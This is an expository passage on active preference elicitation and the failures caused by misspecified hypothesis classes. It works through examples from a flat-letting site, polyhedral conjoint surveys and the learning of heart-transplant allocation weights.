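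The last column gives the chance that the learned weight mispredicts the tenant's choice between two random flats, with all scores equally likely. If two flats differ by Δ₁ in space and Δ₂ in quiet, and their midpoint is (m₁, m₂), then their true rewards differ by exactly Δ₁·m₂ + Δ₂·m₁. The tenant therefore answers every comparison as if w were m₂/(m₁ + m₂), however much the flats differ, and averaging over all pairs gives the percentages. The best weight for random pairs is 0.5, which mispredicts one choice in twelve, but the learner rules it out within three questions in all four runs.

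Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006) explain in *Agnostic Active Learning* what goes wrong in such cases. If some hypothesis in the class is perfect, the learner can eliminate a candidate after one wrong prediction, however it chose the question. If none is perfect, a candidate that does badly on the questions the learner asks may still be the best in the class over the distribution of questions on which it will be evaluated.

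More questions don't help, because further offers from the roomy flat only narrow the interval around 0.2. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives a similar example in which a learner looks for a cut-off on a line. The data lie in four groups, with 90 per cent of the points in the two outer ones. The learner first requests labels for random points, which usually come from the outer groups. It then queries only points near its current cut-off, which lies inside one of the small groups. It never queries the other small group, whose labels are the opposite of what it assumes. Even with unlimited labels, it settles on a cut-off with 5 per cent errors when another has 2.5 per cent. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2009), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, note that several early active-learning algorithms have this defect when no hypothesis fits perfectly.

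The letting site's error does more harm when it chooses a flat for the tenant. With w = 0.2, it values a flat scoring (0.05, 0.95) at 0.77 and one scoring (0.5, 0.5) at 0.5, so it picks the first. The tenant gets a true reward of 0.0475 instead of 0.25. If the site also listed a flat at (0.95, 0.05), better questions about w would not be enough, because no weight in the class ranks the balanced flat strictly first. Weights below one half rank the very quiet flat first, weights above one half rank the very roomy flat first, and w = 0.5 ties all three.

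The tiny steps are an idealization. In the last question of the first run, the swap changes the tenant's reward by about 0.00003, from a base of 0.16. Miettinen notes that people cannot perceive changes below some threshold, the just noticeable difference, and cites an example in which this made a method stop at a wrong solution. But larger steps do not remove the error. With s = 0.1, the answers from the roomy flat lead the learner to about 0.185.

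The starting flats in this example make the error unusually large, and simulations with a wider spread of questions give more mixed results. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people who accepted or refused gambles drawn from a set of 200. The learner assumed they followed expected utility theory, the classical account of choice under risk. When this assumption was correct, adaptive and random questions led to equally good predictions, and adaptive questions reached that accuracy sooner. But adaptive questions led to worse predictions than random ones when the simulated people followed cumulative prospect theory, which describes actual choices better.

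Keswani and colleagues tested linear learners on simulated people whose rewards contained products of features. After 30 comparisons, adaptive questions still beat random ones if there were few products relative to the number of features. Accuracy fell as products were added, and with severe misspecification the two kinds of question did about equally well. The learners and the kinds of misspecification differ too much between the two studies to say which result is typical. In both, though, severe misspecification removed the advantage of adaptive questions over random ones.

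### Why the version space never empties

None of the four runs produced a contradiction, and bisection never can. When the remaining rewards disagree on a question, as they do at every central cut, some are consistent with "yes" and the others with "no". Either answer therefore leaves at least one reward in the version space, no matter how many such questions the learner asks.

The proof assumes nothing about the person or the shape of the class, and it doesn't require questions that split the surviving hypotheses evenly. It also covers a much less demanding rule by Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, which Dasgupta describes. Their learner sees a stream of cases and asks for a label only if the surviving hypotheses disagree about it. Otherwise, it fills in the label they agree on. If the person's true reward lies outside the class, some of those filled-in labels are false, and the learner never detects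 the errors because it doesn't ask for those labels. Dasgupta says the rule makes sense only if some hypothesis in the class fits the data perfectly.

The volume also shrinks whatever the person answers, because the shrinkage factor q limits the fraction that can remain on either side of a cut. If the tenant decides each answer by tossing a coin, seven tosses still leave an interval 1/128 wide. With yes written as 1 and no as 0, the tosses are the binary digits of the interval's lower end, so each of the 128 possible intervals is equally likely, and the one the site ends up with records only the tosses.

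A small version space is therefore no evidence that the hypothesis class is right. After seven questions, the interval is always 1/128 wide, whether the tenant answers by weighted sum, by multiplying, or by tossing a coin, so its width cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

The same goes for methods that control the diameter of the version space as well as its volume. In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) prove that their method shrinks the diameter by at least a fixed proportion in each round of questions. Each round makes as many cuts as there are free weights, at right angles to one another, through the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the region. With two free weights, the remaining region lies in a quarter of a circle, whatever the answers are, and a circle with 71 per cent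 of the old radius covers that quarter. Wei and colleagues assume that a true utility function exists, that its weights lie in the starting region and that nobody makes a mistake. They need these assumptions to show that the region closes in on the person's true weights, but without them it would still close in on some set of weights.

### Questions that can refute the class

The tenant's answer contradicts the class only when every surviving w predicts the opposite answer. After the first run in the table, every surviving w is between 0.195 and 0.203, so all of them predict that the tenant will refuse the offer at t = 0.5. If the site repeats that offer from the roomy flat, the tenant refuses again and the version space stays the same. If the site makes the offer from the quiet flat, the tenant accepts, because 0.5 is below 0.8. Acceptance requires w > 0.5, which rules out every surviving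 w and leaves the version space empty.

The starting flat cancels out of the site's formula, so the site treats the two offers as the same question, which has already been answered. A rule that picks the most informative question therefore gives this one a value of zero, which is correct only if the hypothesis class contains the true reward.

With real people, one contradiction could be a slip. A weighted-sum tenant with w = 0.2 who slipped independently 15 per cent of the time would wrongly accept three offers in a row about once in 300 tries. The 15 per cent rate is within the range that Boerstler and colleagues found on divisive kidney comparisons. Repeating the offer from the same flat helps to measure how often the tenant slips, while changing the flat tests the hypothesis class. New validation questions, like those Zilberstein and colleagues asked their participants, can also test the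 class if they include pairs on which the surviving weights agree.

Contradictions can also appear when a learner fixes several questions before receiving any answers. If the letting site sends out both versions of the t = 0.5 offer together, the tenant's first two answers empty the interval. Miettinen describes a similar problem in an older method by Zionts and Wallenius, in which the person compares the current option with each neighbouring one and the answers become constraints on the weights. If no weights satisfy all the constraints, the oldest are deleted until some do. Miettinen attributes the conflict to inconsistent answers, but *Interactive multicriteria linear programming* (1989) gives another cause. The weights are only a linear approximation to a nonlinear reward, so constraints can clash even if the person is consistent. Deleting constraints loses information, so more questions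 are then needed.

Each round in Wei and colleagues' method is also a small batch. Suppose that two cuts cross at right angles and the surviving region is a thin diagonal strip through the crossing, from lower left to upper right. The answers of anyone in the class will almost always select the lower-left or upper-right quarter. Someone outside the class may select one of the other two quarters, which contain only a tiny part of the strip near the crossing. The region then shrinks suddenly, which ought to be a warning, but a learner that stops when the region is small enough will treat this as success.

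Data the learner did not choose are a better test. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a program that learns which articles someone reads. Its hypotheses are combinations of conditions, such as "about crime and not local". After five articles, two hypotheses remain, and they disagree only about local crime stories. An adaptive learner would ask about one of those stories and finish. But if the user happens to read a music article unrelated to crime, both hypotheses fail and the version space is empty. According to the textbook, the target is therefore not in the class, although one mislabelled example can also empty the version space.

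Suppose the letting site asks ten questions, five from each starting flat, and draws each t at random between 0 and 1. A contradiction arises if the tenant refuses an offer from the roomy flat at some t and accepts one from the quiet flat at a higher t. This happens in about 89 per cent of such surveys, but never with ten bisecting questions. However, the random survey is much less precise. For a weighted-sum tenant with w = 0.5, it leaves an interval about 0.18 wide on average, compared with 0.001 for bisection. A site could get most of both benefits by bisecting first and then asking a few questions about offers from other starting flats.

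### Stopping at a small set or at a satisfied person

Wei and colleagues describe the usual stopping rule for such surveys, which is to stop when the region of possible weights reaches a prescribed size. Another rule is to stop once the remaining hypotheses agree on nearly everything. Dasgupta says in *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* that this second rule is legitimate only under the Bayesian assumption that the truth was drawn from the same distribution the learner uses to weight its hypotheses. That distribution gives no probability to rewards outside the class, so the assumption includes realizability.

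Miettinen writes that an interactive method may stop because it meets a convergence test or because the person is satisfied or tired. She cites Vanderpooten and Vincke, who argue against stopping on any convergence test and say the process should end only when the person is satisfied with a solution or feels that they know enough about the problem.

The choice of learning rule matters for detecting a wrong hypothesis class. Suppose the letting site learns from objections, as the agent of Amin and colleagues does. It recommends the best flat according to c, the midpoint of its interval. If another flat on the list is better by more than 0.05, the tenant objects and names the best one. The site then cuts the interval at c.

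When a weighted-sum tenant with weight w objects, the flat they name is better by more than 0.05 at w but no better at c. The difference between two flats' rewards changes by at most twice the change in weight, so w and c must be more than 0.025 apart. This is possible only if the interval is wider than 0.05. The interval is 1 wide at the first objection and halves after each one, so it is 1/16 wide at the fifth and would be 1/32, or about 0.03, at a sixth. That is too narrow, so a weighted-sum tenant can object at most five times.

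Suppose the list contains (0.05, 0.95), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.95, 0.05), and the tenant is the one who multiplies. At c = 0.5 the site rates all three flats equally and happens to recommend the very quiet one. The tenant objects and names the balanced one, so the site moves to the upper half of the interval. From then on it recommends the very roomy flat, and the tenant objects each time, at c = 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and 0.53125. After five objections the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.53125.

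A site that stops when the interval is narrower than 0.05 stops here. It reports w ≈ 0.516 and recommends the very roomy flat, which the tenant has just rejected four times. A site that continues until the tenant is satisfied recommends the same flat and receives a sixth objection, which proves that the tenant either does not use a weighted sum or has answered incorrectly. The interval halves after every objection, whoever the tenant is, so the first site always stops within the bound and can never receive this proof.

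The site would detect the problem sooner if it recorded the exact inequality from each objection instead of cutting the interval at c. The first objection implies w > 0.5 and the second implies w < 0.5, so no value of w remains after the second.

Waiting until the tenant is satisfied reveals a wrong hypothesis class only if the tenant sees options for which the error matters. If every flat on the list scores within 0.05 of (0.8, 0.2) on both features, the tenant's loss from using a site that has learned w = 0.2 never exceeds 0.01, and the tenant does not object. The rule also depends on the tenant's patience. Miettinen reports experiments in which people were unwilling to wait long for progress. A tenant who gives up after the third bad recommendation leaves the same record as one who is content with the fourth.

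## Polyhedral surveys in marketing: contradictory answers and empty sets

Market researchers have used analytic-centre cuts in practice the longest. They use them in conjoint analysis, which surveys people by asking them to compare whole products and infers from their answers how much each feature matters to them. The model is the same weighted sum as the letting site's model, but marketers call the weights partworths.

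In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation* (2002), Toubia, Simester and Hauser asked people to rate how much better one product was than another. A version with Ely Dahan as a fourth author appeared in 2003. In *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (2004), Toubia, Hauser and Simester asked only which of several products people would choose. Ratings can contradict each other, but the choices in the 2004 method never do, so the two methods behave quite differently when a person's preferences lie outside the hypothesis class.

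### Cutting across the longest axis

A rating gives an equation, while a plain comparison gives only an inequality. Let *x* be the difference between the two products' features. If a person rates the first product as *a* points better, their weights *w* satisfy *w*·*x* = *a*, which leaves only a flat slice of the version space. Each new rating removes another dimension, so with 20 weights, 12 ratings leave an eight-dimensional region of candidates.

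Toubia and colleagues aim each question at the direction they know least about. Cuts that only reduce volume can leave a long, thin region, and cutting across the longest axis helps prevent this. Finding the longest line inside a polytope requires comparing all its corners, which takes too long when there are many features. They therefore use a formula by Sonnevend to approximate the polytope by an ellipsoid around its analytic centre, and take the ellipsoid's longest axis. They then ask the person to compare the two products whose difference x is closest to parallel with that axis. The analytic centre is also their running estimate of the person's weights.

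The choice version needs an extra step to turn a direction in the space of weights into actual products. For a question with four products, the method of Toubia and colleagues works as follows:

1. Find the analytic centre and the two longest axes of the ellipsoid.
2. Follow each axis in both directions to the edge of the version space, which gives four extreme sets of weights.
3. For each extreme set, find the product that a buyer with those weights would pick on a fixed budget, if each feature cost as much as its weight at the analytic centre.

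With these prices, all four products are about equally attractive to a buyer at the centre, so the cuts pass close to the centre. Each choice of one product over the other three gives three inequalities.

### When no weights are left

Suppose a survey must estimate ten weights. Ten independent ratings reduce the version space to a single point, so every later rating tests the hypothesis class. If a buyer's ratings follow a weighted sum exactly, all the later ratings will be consistent with that point. But real people's ratings are inconsistent, and Toubia and colleagues expect the version space to become empty even before the ratings outnumber the weights.

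They then relax each equation w·x = a to a band, a − δ ≤ w·x ≤ a + δ, and use a linear program to find the smallest δ for which some weights satisfy every band. This minimizes the largest error in any answer. They take the analytic centre of the new region as the estimate. They also mention minimizing the sum of the errors or of their squares, and report that the choice made little difference in exploratory simulations. From then on, the survey picks its questions by an older rule, because the polyhedral rule has no version space to use.

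The method uses the smallest relaxation δ that accommodates all the answers. Because δ has no upper limit, the method always returns an estimate. Toubia and colleagues treat δ as an index of response error, which is fair if the person's reward is a weighted sum.

Suppose a tenant rates three flats against a small, noisy one. This tenant, like the earlier one, multiplies space by quiet and so badly wants a flat with both.

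| Flat | Tenant's rating | Relaxed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Large, noisy | 10 | 23.3 |
| Small, quiet | 10 | 23.3 |
| Large, quiet | 60 | 46.7 |

A weighted sum would need two weights of 10 to add up to 60. The smallest δ that reconciles the three ratings is 13.3, one third of the missing 40 points, and it leaves exactly one pair of weights, 23.3 and 23.3. The tenant meant every answer, so this estimate is wrong about all three flats. It would be a sensible compromise if the tenant's reward were a weighted sum and the ratings contained slips. If the tenant also values a balcony at 15 points in any flat, they prefer a small, noisy flat with a balcony to a large, noisy one without. A site that values the balcony correctly but uses 23.3 for size will recommend the large flat instead.

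The contradiction also makes estimates based on unrelated answers less precise. The program minimizes only the largest error, so any other rating can be off by up to 13.3 points without increasing it. The balcony's weight could be anywhere from 1.7 to 28.3, although the tenant gave it as exactly 15.

Noisy ratings and preferences that don't fit a weighted sum can produce a similar δ. In their simulations, Toubia and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 30 points to the ratings. With that much noise, a tenant whose preferences are a weighted sum, with weights well above zero, would produce an average δ of about 14 from these three questions. Averaging nine repetitions of each question would reduce this to 4.6, while δ for the tenant who wants both features would still be 13.3.

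The survey might never ask the third question. Under the survey's model, the first two ratings determine both weights, so the next questions turn to features whose weights are less certain. If the survey stops before it has as many ratings as weights, it may report weights of 10 and 10 without encountering a contradiction, which undervalues the large, quiet flat by 40 points. Toubia and colleagues recommend their method mainly for such short surveys.

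Their remedy is to recode two interacting features as one feature with four levels. The three ratings then fit exactly, but the researcher has to know which features interact. Including every pairwise interaction among ten two-level features would increase the number of weights from 10 to 55, which is too many for a short survey.

The choice version never needs to relax anything because, as with bisection at the letting site, the version space cannot become empty, whoever is answering. Each product on the screen is the favourite of a buyer with one of the four extreme sets of weights, all still in the version space. Whichever product the person chooses, that buyer's weights remain in the version space.

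Toubia and colleagues used this version to help a business school redesign its executive programmes. Each of the 354 respondents answered 12 questions, choosing each time among four programmes described by eight features. The analytic centre matched all 12 of every respondent's answers, as the method guarantees for any of the roughly 16.8 million possible sets of answers.

They also checked how well the estimate after each question predicted the rest of the survey. It correctly predicted about one in four of the remaining answers, almost exactly the rate expected in theory if each question is evenly balanced among the remaining candidates. Random clicking would have produced the same figure, since any prediction of a random choice among four options is right a quarter of the time. Neither result is evidence that these respondents weighed the features and added them up.

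### How the advantage changes with response error

Toubia and colleagues first simulated the rating version on 1,000 respondents with ten weights each, drawn at random between 0 and 100. It estimated the weights more accurately than a fixed survey designed for the same number of questions when there were fewer than 15 questions, and slightly less accurately when there were more. The polyhedral estimates had no detectable overall bias until the version space became empty, but a bias then appeared and reached about 6 per cent by the twentieth question. They attribute this bias to the older question rule, which chooses questions using earlier answers and so is affected by the errors in them. When they simulated respondents who tire, so that noise grows with each question, accuracy improved for the first 10 to 12 questions and then got worse.

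In the simulations of the choice version, respondents' answers were set to be either accurate or noisy, and their tastes either similar or varied. Each condition had 1,000 simulated respondents, who each answered 16 questions with four products per question. Toubia and colleagues compared polyhedral questions with random ones, a standard balanced design, and a design tailored to the average respondent in a pilot survey. The table shows the error in the estimated weights as a fraction of the average weight. All the estimates come from hierarchical Bayes, a statistical method that fills gaps in one person's data with information from the other respondents.

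| Answers | Tastes | Random | Balanced | Tailored to average | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Similar | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Accurate | Varied | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Noisy | Similar | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |
| Noisy | Varied | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |

Polyhedral questions gave the smallest error when answers were accurate and the largest when they were noisy. When the analytic centre was the estimate, they also did best for noisy answers and varied tastes, with an error of 0.880 against 0.950 for the balanced design. Toubia and colleagues conclude that it may be best not to adapt the questions when answers are noisy and tastes are similar.

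It is hard to say which rows apply to real people, because the business-school respondents averaged 1.5 on the answer-accuracy scale, between the simulations' 0.5 for noisy respondents and 3.0 for accurate ones. Every simulated respondent also had a true set of weights, so the simulations measure how well the method works when respondents make errors, but not the effect of interactions missing from the model.

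### Predicting what people choose

People's actual choices are a fairer test because they need not follow a weighted sum. In *Application and Test of Web-based Adaptive Polyhedral Conjoint Analysis*, Dahan, Hauser and colleagues tried the rating version on laptop bags. They randomly assigned 330 respondents to a polyhedral survey, a fixed one, or Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, then the leading commercial program for adapting questions to each person. Afterwards the respondents ranked five real bags and received one of them, plus the difference between its price and $100.

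According to Toubia and colleagues, the predictions from 16 polyhedral questions had a correlation of 0.68 with these rankings, compared with 0.54 for the fixed survey and 0.52 for the commercial program. Eight polyhedral questions gave a correlation of 0.59. This is good evidence that the method can do well with real products, at least against those two alternatives.

The polyhedral method did less well against a survey that asked people directly which features mattered to them. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences* (Netzer and Srinivasan, 2011), some respondents ranked the features of a digital camera by importance and then divided 100 points between two features at a time, with a computer choosing the pairs. Others answered 21 rating questions chosen by the polyhedral method or by the commercial program. Everyone had already ranked two sets of four cameras, and the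 researchers checked how often each method predicted the person's first choice.

The direct method was right 61 per cent of the time, the polyhedral method 44 per cent and the commercial program 40 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. When hierarchical Bayes replaced the original estimates, the direct method still led the polyhedral method, by 64 per cent to 48. Even the ranking with a single division of points reached 52 per cent.

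The groups had only about 50 people each, and the cameras were hypothetical. The polyhedral survey also took six to eight seconds to move between questions, which may have made respondents less attentive. But other results in the study suggest that these limitations don't fully explain its weaker predictions. Respondents in the two rival groups gave simple importance ratings before their 21 comparisons, and these ratings predicted their choices at least as well as the full surveys did. The polyhedral estimates also made the features look too similar in importance. Even after Netzer and Srinivasan stretched the differences by the amount that gave the best predictions, the direct method was still significantly better.

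The two studies are compatible. The polyhedral method beat the commercial program in both, although the difference in the camera study was small enough to be due to chance. Netzer and Srinivasan's second study, on laptops, did not include the polyhedral method.

All the methods in the camera study value a camera by adding up the values of its features, so the 17-point gap between the direct and polyhedral methods comes from how they collect and process answers, not from a wider hypothesis class. The direct method still missed 39 per cent of first choices. Some of those misses may come from people who do not add up features, but the study was not designed to separate these from misses caused by people changing their minds.

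### Letting answers be wrong

*Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) adapts the method so that a wrong answer no longer rules out the true weights permanently. It treats the version space as a probability distribution and accounts for the chance of a wrong answer both when choosing questions and when estimating the weights. If people answer a two-way choice wrongly 15 per cent of the time, for example, the weights on the rejected side of a cut can keep a relative probability of 0.15, against 0.85 for the others, and later answers can raise it again.

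The method can also start from what researchers already know about buyers, whereas the original implicitly treats all weights as equally likely. In simulations, these changes improved the polyhedral method in the conditions where it had been weak. A field experiment with over 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand gave results that Toubia, Hauser and Garcia call promising.

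Sauré and Vielma's ellipsoidal method (2019) represents the learner's uncertainty by a probability distribution over the weights instead of a polytope, as Wei and colleagues describe it. Bayesian methods of this type choose questions to shrink the ellipsoid that contains most of the probability. In *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026) credit the ellipsoidal method with extending the polyhedral approach to very noisy answers.

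Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) keep the polytope but allow some answers to be wrong. In Wei and colleagues' account, each past answer has a binary variable that flips the answer when set to one. An integer program chooses which answers to flip, up to a fixed number, so the survey can continue with useful questions after a contradiction. The approach also allows for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

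These repairs help with slips, but they can go wrong when a person means every answer. The person described earlier, who cares whether a kidney patient has any dependents but not how many, gave two answers that left no possible weights. Flipping either answer brings some weights back, but this treats a real preference as a mistake. Using a probability distribution can do the same more gradually, by treating one of the answers as an unlikely slip.

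### Wider classes

Two papers from 2026 widen the hypothesis class instead. Wei and colleagues still assume a weighted sum when there are several features, but they also adapt their method to a curved utility function for a single quantity, such as money. They describe the curve by how much it rises between chosen amounts, called breakpoints.

Suppose a utility function has breakpoints at $0, $50 and $100, and rises by v₁ over the first half and v₂ over the second, with v₁ + v₂ = 1. A person who prefers $50 for certain to a 60 per cent chance of $100 reveals that v₁ > 0.6. Even if the utility is curved, the answer is a linear cut in the space of increments. Wei and colleagues can therefore choose their cuts first and then construct pairs of lotteries that produce them. They prove that, if the true utility function is linear between breakpoints, the distance between it and the estimate shrinks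 by at least a fixed proportion per round.

A smooth utility function is outside that class, so careless questions can remove the best candidate even if the person answers truthfully. Suppose the true utility is the square root of the fraction of $100 received, so $50 is worth 0.707 and $75 is worth 0.866. The person prefers $75 for certain to an 86 per cent chance of $100. A learner that assumes utility is linear between $50 and $100 concludes that v₁ is above 0.72, which rules out the correct value of 0.707.

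Wei and colleagues avoid this by using only breakpoints as lottery outcomes, because the straight-line model and the true function can agree exactly there. They add breakpoints during the survey, and their error bound has one part for the straight-line approximation and one for the increments that are still uncertain. This is a rare case in which the designer knows how far the class is from the truth and can reduce that distance. The proof still requires error-free answers and a person who maximizes expected utility. The utility function must also never decrease as the amount rises, and its slope must be bounded.

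Zhang and colleagues replace expected utility with cumulative prospect theory, the model that Sloman and colleagues' simulated gamblers followed. In this theory, people judge gains and losses from a reference point and distort probabilities. The learner has to find a value function and two distortion functions, one for gains and one for losses. In general, a person's answers depend on products of these unknowns, so the constraints they give are not linear. Zhang and colleagues therefore design four types of question that give linear constraints.

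They assume that the value function is S-shaped and that the distortions follow the opposite pattern, as many experiments have found. The outcomes are still amounts on a single scale, so the tenant who wants a flat that is both large and quiet remains outside the class. The numerical tests used synthetic answers from functions with the assumed shapes, so they do not show what happens when a person's value function or distortions have other shapes.

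## Eliciting values for heart transplant allocation with analytic-centre cuts

The heart-transplant study by Zilberstein and colleagues starts with the same kind of cut as the polyhedral surveys, then adds a second phase with a proven bound on the expected number of questions. The same participants later answered new questions, so the certified accuracy of the weights can be compared with their later choices.

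### Comparing the results of two policies

Earlier surveys on organ allocation mostly asked which of two patients should come first. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, because people may know what they want a transplant system to achieve without knowing which ranking of patients would achieve it. They instead ask participants to compare the results of two imaginary policies on six measures.

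| Measure | Worst to best | Average learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of patients still waiting | 50% to 100% | 0.28 |
| Patients who get a heart within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 |
| Transplant rate, patients from poor areas | 20% to 80% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 |
| Miles a heart travels | 1,000 to 0 | 0.04 |

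The learner rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of the six scores. Zilberstein and colleagues chose this class partly because learning a utility that is assumed only to rise with every score can take exponentially many questions.

In one survey question, policy B gains 2,447 more life years annually than policy A and has 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list. But under B, 95 fewer patients receive a heart within a year, and 55 fewer hearts go to patients from poor areas. Participants can choose A, B or "too close to call".

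The first phase asks up to 30 such questions. To build each one, the learner starts from the profile (the list of six scores) proportional to the weights at the analytic centre. It then moves equally far in two opposite directions to get two profiles that someone with those weights would like equally. Like the polyhedral surveys, it picks the direction in which the version space is roughly longest.

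To allow for small errors, the learner also discards weights only if they score the rejected policy more than 0.01 above the chosen one, or if they score two policies more than 0.01 apart when the person judged them too close to call. The central weights are kept whichever of the three answers the person gives so, as with other central cuts, the version space cannot become empty in this phase.

The first phase ends early if the diameter of the version space is small enough. But the diameter often stays too large, because the volume can fall without the diameter falling much, and the second phase then begins.

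### Sieving, step by step

The second phase adapts iterative sieving, an algorithm from *Combinatorial Optimization using Comparison Oracles* (Cohen-Addad, d'Orsi and colleagues, 2025). The paper studies how to find the best item in a large finite set when each item's value is an unknown weighted sum and the only questions allowed are comparisons between items in the set.

Zilberstein and colleagues turn the search for weights into this problem by using only profiles of length one, meaning that the squares of the six scores add up to one. Among these, a weighted sum w·x is largest for the profile that points in the same direction as w, so a person's favourite profile reveals their weights. The learner covers the possible profiles with a grid of millions of candidates and proceeds as follows:

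1. Draw a random sample of about 2k candidates, where k is proportional to d·log(1/ε), and add the best profile found so far.
2. Ask the person enough comparisons to sort the sample from best to worst. Call the new best profile y.
3. Delete every candidate that cannot be better than y, given the sorted order.
4. Repeat until at most 2k candidates remain, then find the best of them by direct comparison.

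The third step removes the need for most of the questions. With two features, such as the letting site's space and quiet, the profiles lie on a quarter circle running from 0° (all space) to 90° (all quiet). A tenant who scores profiles by a weighted sum of the features ranks them by how close they are to a favourite angle. Suppose the sample contains 30°, 45° and 70°, and the tenant ranks 45° first, 30° second and 70° last. Preferring 45° to 30° puts the favourite above 37.5°, and preferring 30° to 70° puts it below 50°. A tenant with a favourite in that range prefers the profile at 45° to any profile below 30° or above 55°. The learner can therefore delete those profiles, which make up 72 per cent of the quarter circle, without asking about them.

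Cohen-Addad and colleagues call the set of such implications the envelope of the sorted list. They define the conic dimension, k, of a set as the length of the longest list in which no item's ranking against the first follows from the sorted order of the items before it. Each round deletes at least half the candidates on average. If we go through all N candidates from best to worst, each one that the sampled candidates above it fail to rule out has a 2k/N chance of being in the sample itself. Each one that is in the sample extends a list that cannot grow beyond k, so the average number of candidates not ruled out this way is at most k ÷ (2k/N) = N/2.

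This leads to a total of order k·log k·log N comparisons. In the transplant study both k and log N are of order d·log(1/ε), with a small margin of error built into the definition of k, so the expected number of questions is

O(d² log²(1/ε) log(d log(1/ε))),

plus at most 30 for the first phase. The average is over the learner's random samples, so the bound holds for any weights the person might have. For six measures and ε = 0.05, the formula without its constant factor comes to about 930. No participant answered more than 74 questions, because the first phase leaves far fewer candidates to sieve.

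### Deletions that depend on the true weights

The combined method also deletes a candidate if no weights consistent with both the first-phase cuts and the current sorted order make it better than y. The proof that this is safe relies on the true weights being consistent with both, and so being among the weights the rule checks. If an error in the first phase has removed the true weights, the rule may delete the person's favourite profile, and no later step restores it.

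The cuts and the sorted order can also contradict each other, leaving no weights that satisfy both. The rule as written then deletes every candidate except y, because a condition on all remaining weights holds trivially when none remain. The algorithm returns y as if it had converged quickly.

Truthful answers can mislead the original sieving rule too. Suppose a tenant wants as much quiet as possible but finds any flat with a space score below 0.4 unliveable. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, treat thresholds like this as one of several ways people edit a feature before comparing options. The space scores at 30°, 45° and 70° are 0.87, 0.71 and 0.34, so this tenant gives the same ranking as before: 45°, 30°, 70°. The learner deletes everything above 55°, including the tenant's favourite at about 66°. In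 the next round the tenant might prefer 54° to 50°, which implies a favourite above 52°, although the first ranking implied one below 50°. The learner doesn't keep rankings from earlier rounds, so it misses the conflict and settles near 55°.

Sorting assumes that preferences are transitive without testing every comparison. Cousins and colleagues also describe tallying, in which people count the features that favour each option and ignore by how much. Suppose three policies have scores on three measures in the proportions 3:1:2, 2:3:1 and 1:2:3. By tallying, the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, so no utility function of any shape fits. After the first two results, a sorting procedure would wrongly infer that the first policy beats the third, without querying that pair.

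If all profiles have length one, some nonlinear utilities can't be distinguished from linear ones, however many questions are asked. For two features, (x₁ + x₂)² = 1 + 2x₁x₂ on the quarter circle, so the tenant who multiplies space by quiet ranks every profile exactly as a tenant who adds the two with equal weights. Real flats and policies are not confined to length one, and there the two tenants can disagree, for example about whether a balanced flat is better than a very quiet one.

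### Simulated answers

Zilberstein and colleagues first tried the method on simulated people with random weights on six measures. They simulated 20 people for each target accuracy and allowed up to 250 questions. Random questions did not reach the target within that limit. Sieving alone needed over 100 questions for the stricter targets, and analytic-centre cuts alone needed up to about 50. The combined method needed fewer than either, and about as many as attribute-wise binary search, their name for the algorithm of Ge and colleagues.

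They preferred the combined method because it handled noise better. They added a random amount between −δ and δ to the utility of one option in each comparison and aimed for an error of 0.05 in the weights. Binary search deteriorated most as δ grew. The combined method's error was 30 per cent lower and stayed below 0.35 even when δ was 0.1.

An error of 0.35 is still seven times the target. The comparison may also be unfair to binary search, since the bound quoted for it applies to its noise-free version, not the one with majority votes. Zilberstein and colleagues had tuned their own method's settings in simulation. All the simulated people had true weights, so these results concern mistaken answers, not misspecification.

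The guarantees are also weaker when answers are noisy. To limit the damage from wrong answers, the deployed version restricts how many comparisons a deletion can combine and how heavily it can weight them. With the settings used in the survey, answers that are off by at most 0.01 can still lead it to delete a profile that is better than y by 0.04. For profiles of length one, the loss in utility is half the squared distance from the true weights, so a loss of 0.04 corresponds to an error of 0.28. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.05 would require a loss of no more than 0.00125. Zilberstein and colleagues note that their bound on the number of questions does not automatically apply to this version.

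### Ten fresh questions

Zilberstein and colleagues recruited participants from academic communities. Twenty-six people finished, 14 of whom had doctorates. They answered 39.8 questions on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Another 22 people gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers excluded them. If these people left because they found it unnatural to trade six numbers against each other, excluding them makes the weighted sum look better than it is, but the researchers did not record their reasons.

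Each participant who finished then answered ten random comparisons that the learner had not used. A disagreement is an answer that the person's learned weights do not predict.

| Tolerance | Agreement, all answers | Agreement without "too close to call" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

With no tolerance, an answer of "too close to call" counts as correct only if the learned utilities are exactly equal, which almost never happens. There were 12 "too close to call" answers, so the last column is the fairer measure.

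With the lenient tolerance of 0.1, a choice counts as correct even if the chosen policy's learned utility is up to 0.1 lower than the other's. In the question about policies A and B above, the average weights put B ahead by about 0.084, so a participant with those weights could choose A, accepting 692 more deaths a year, and the choice would still count as correct.

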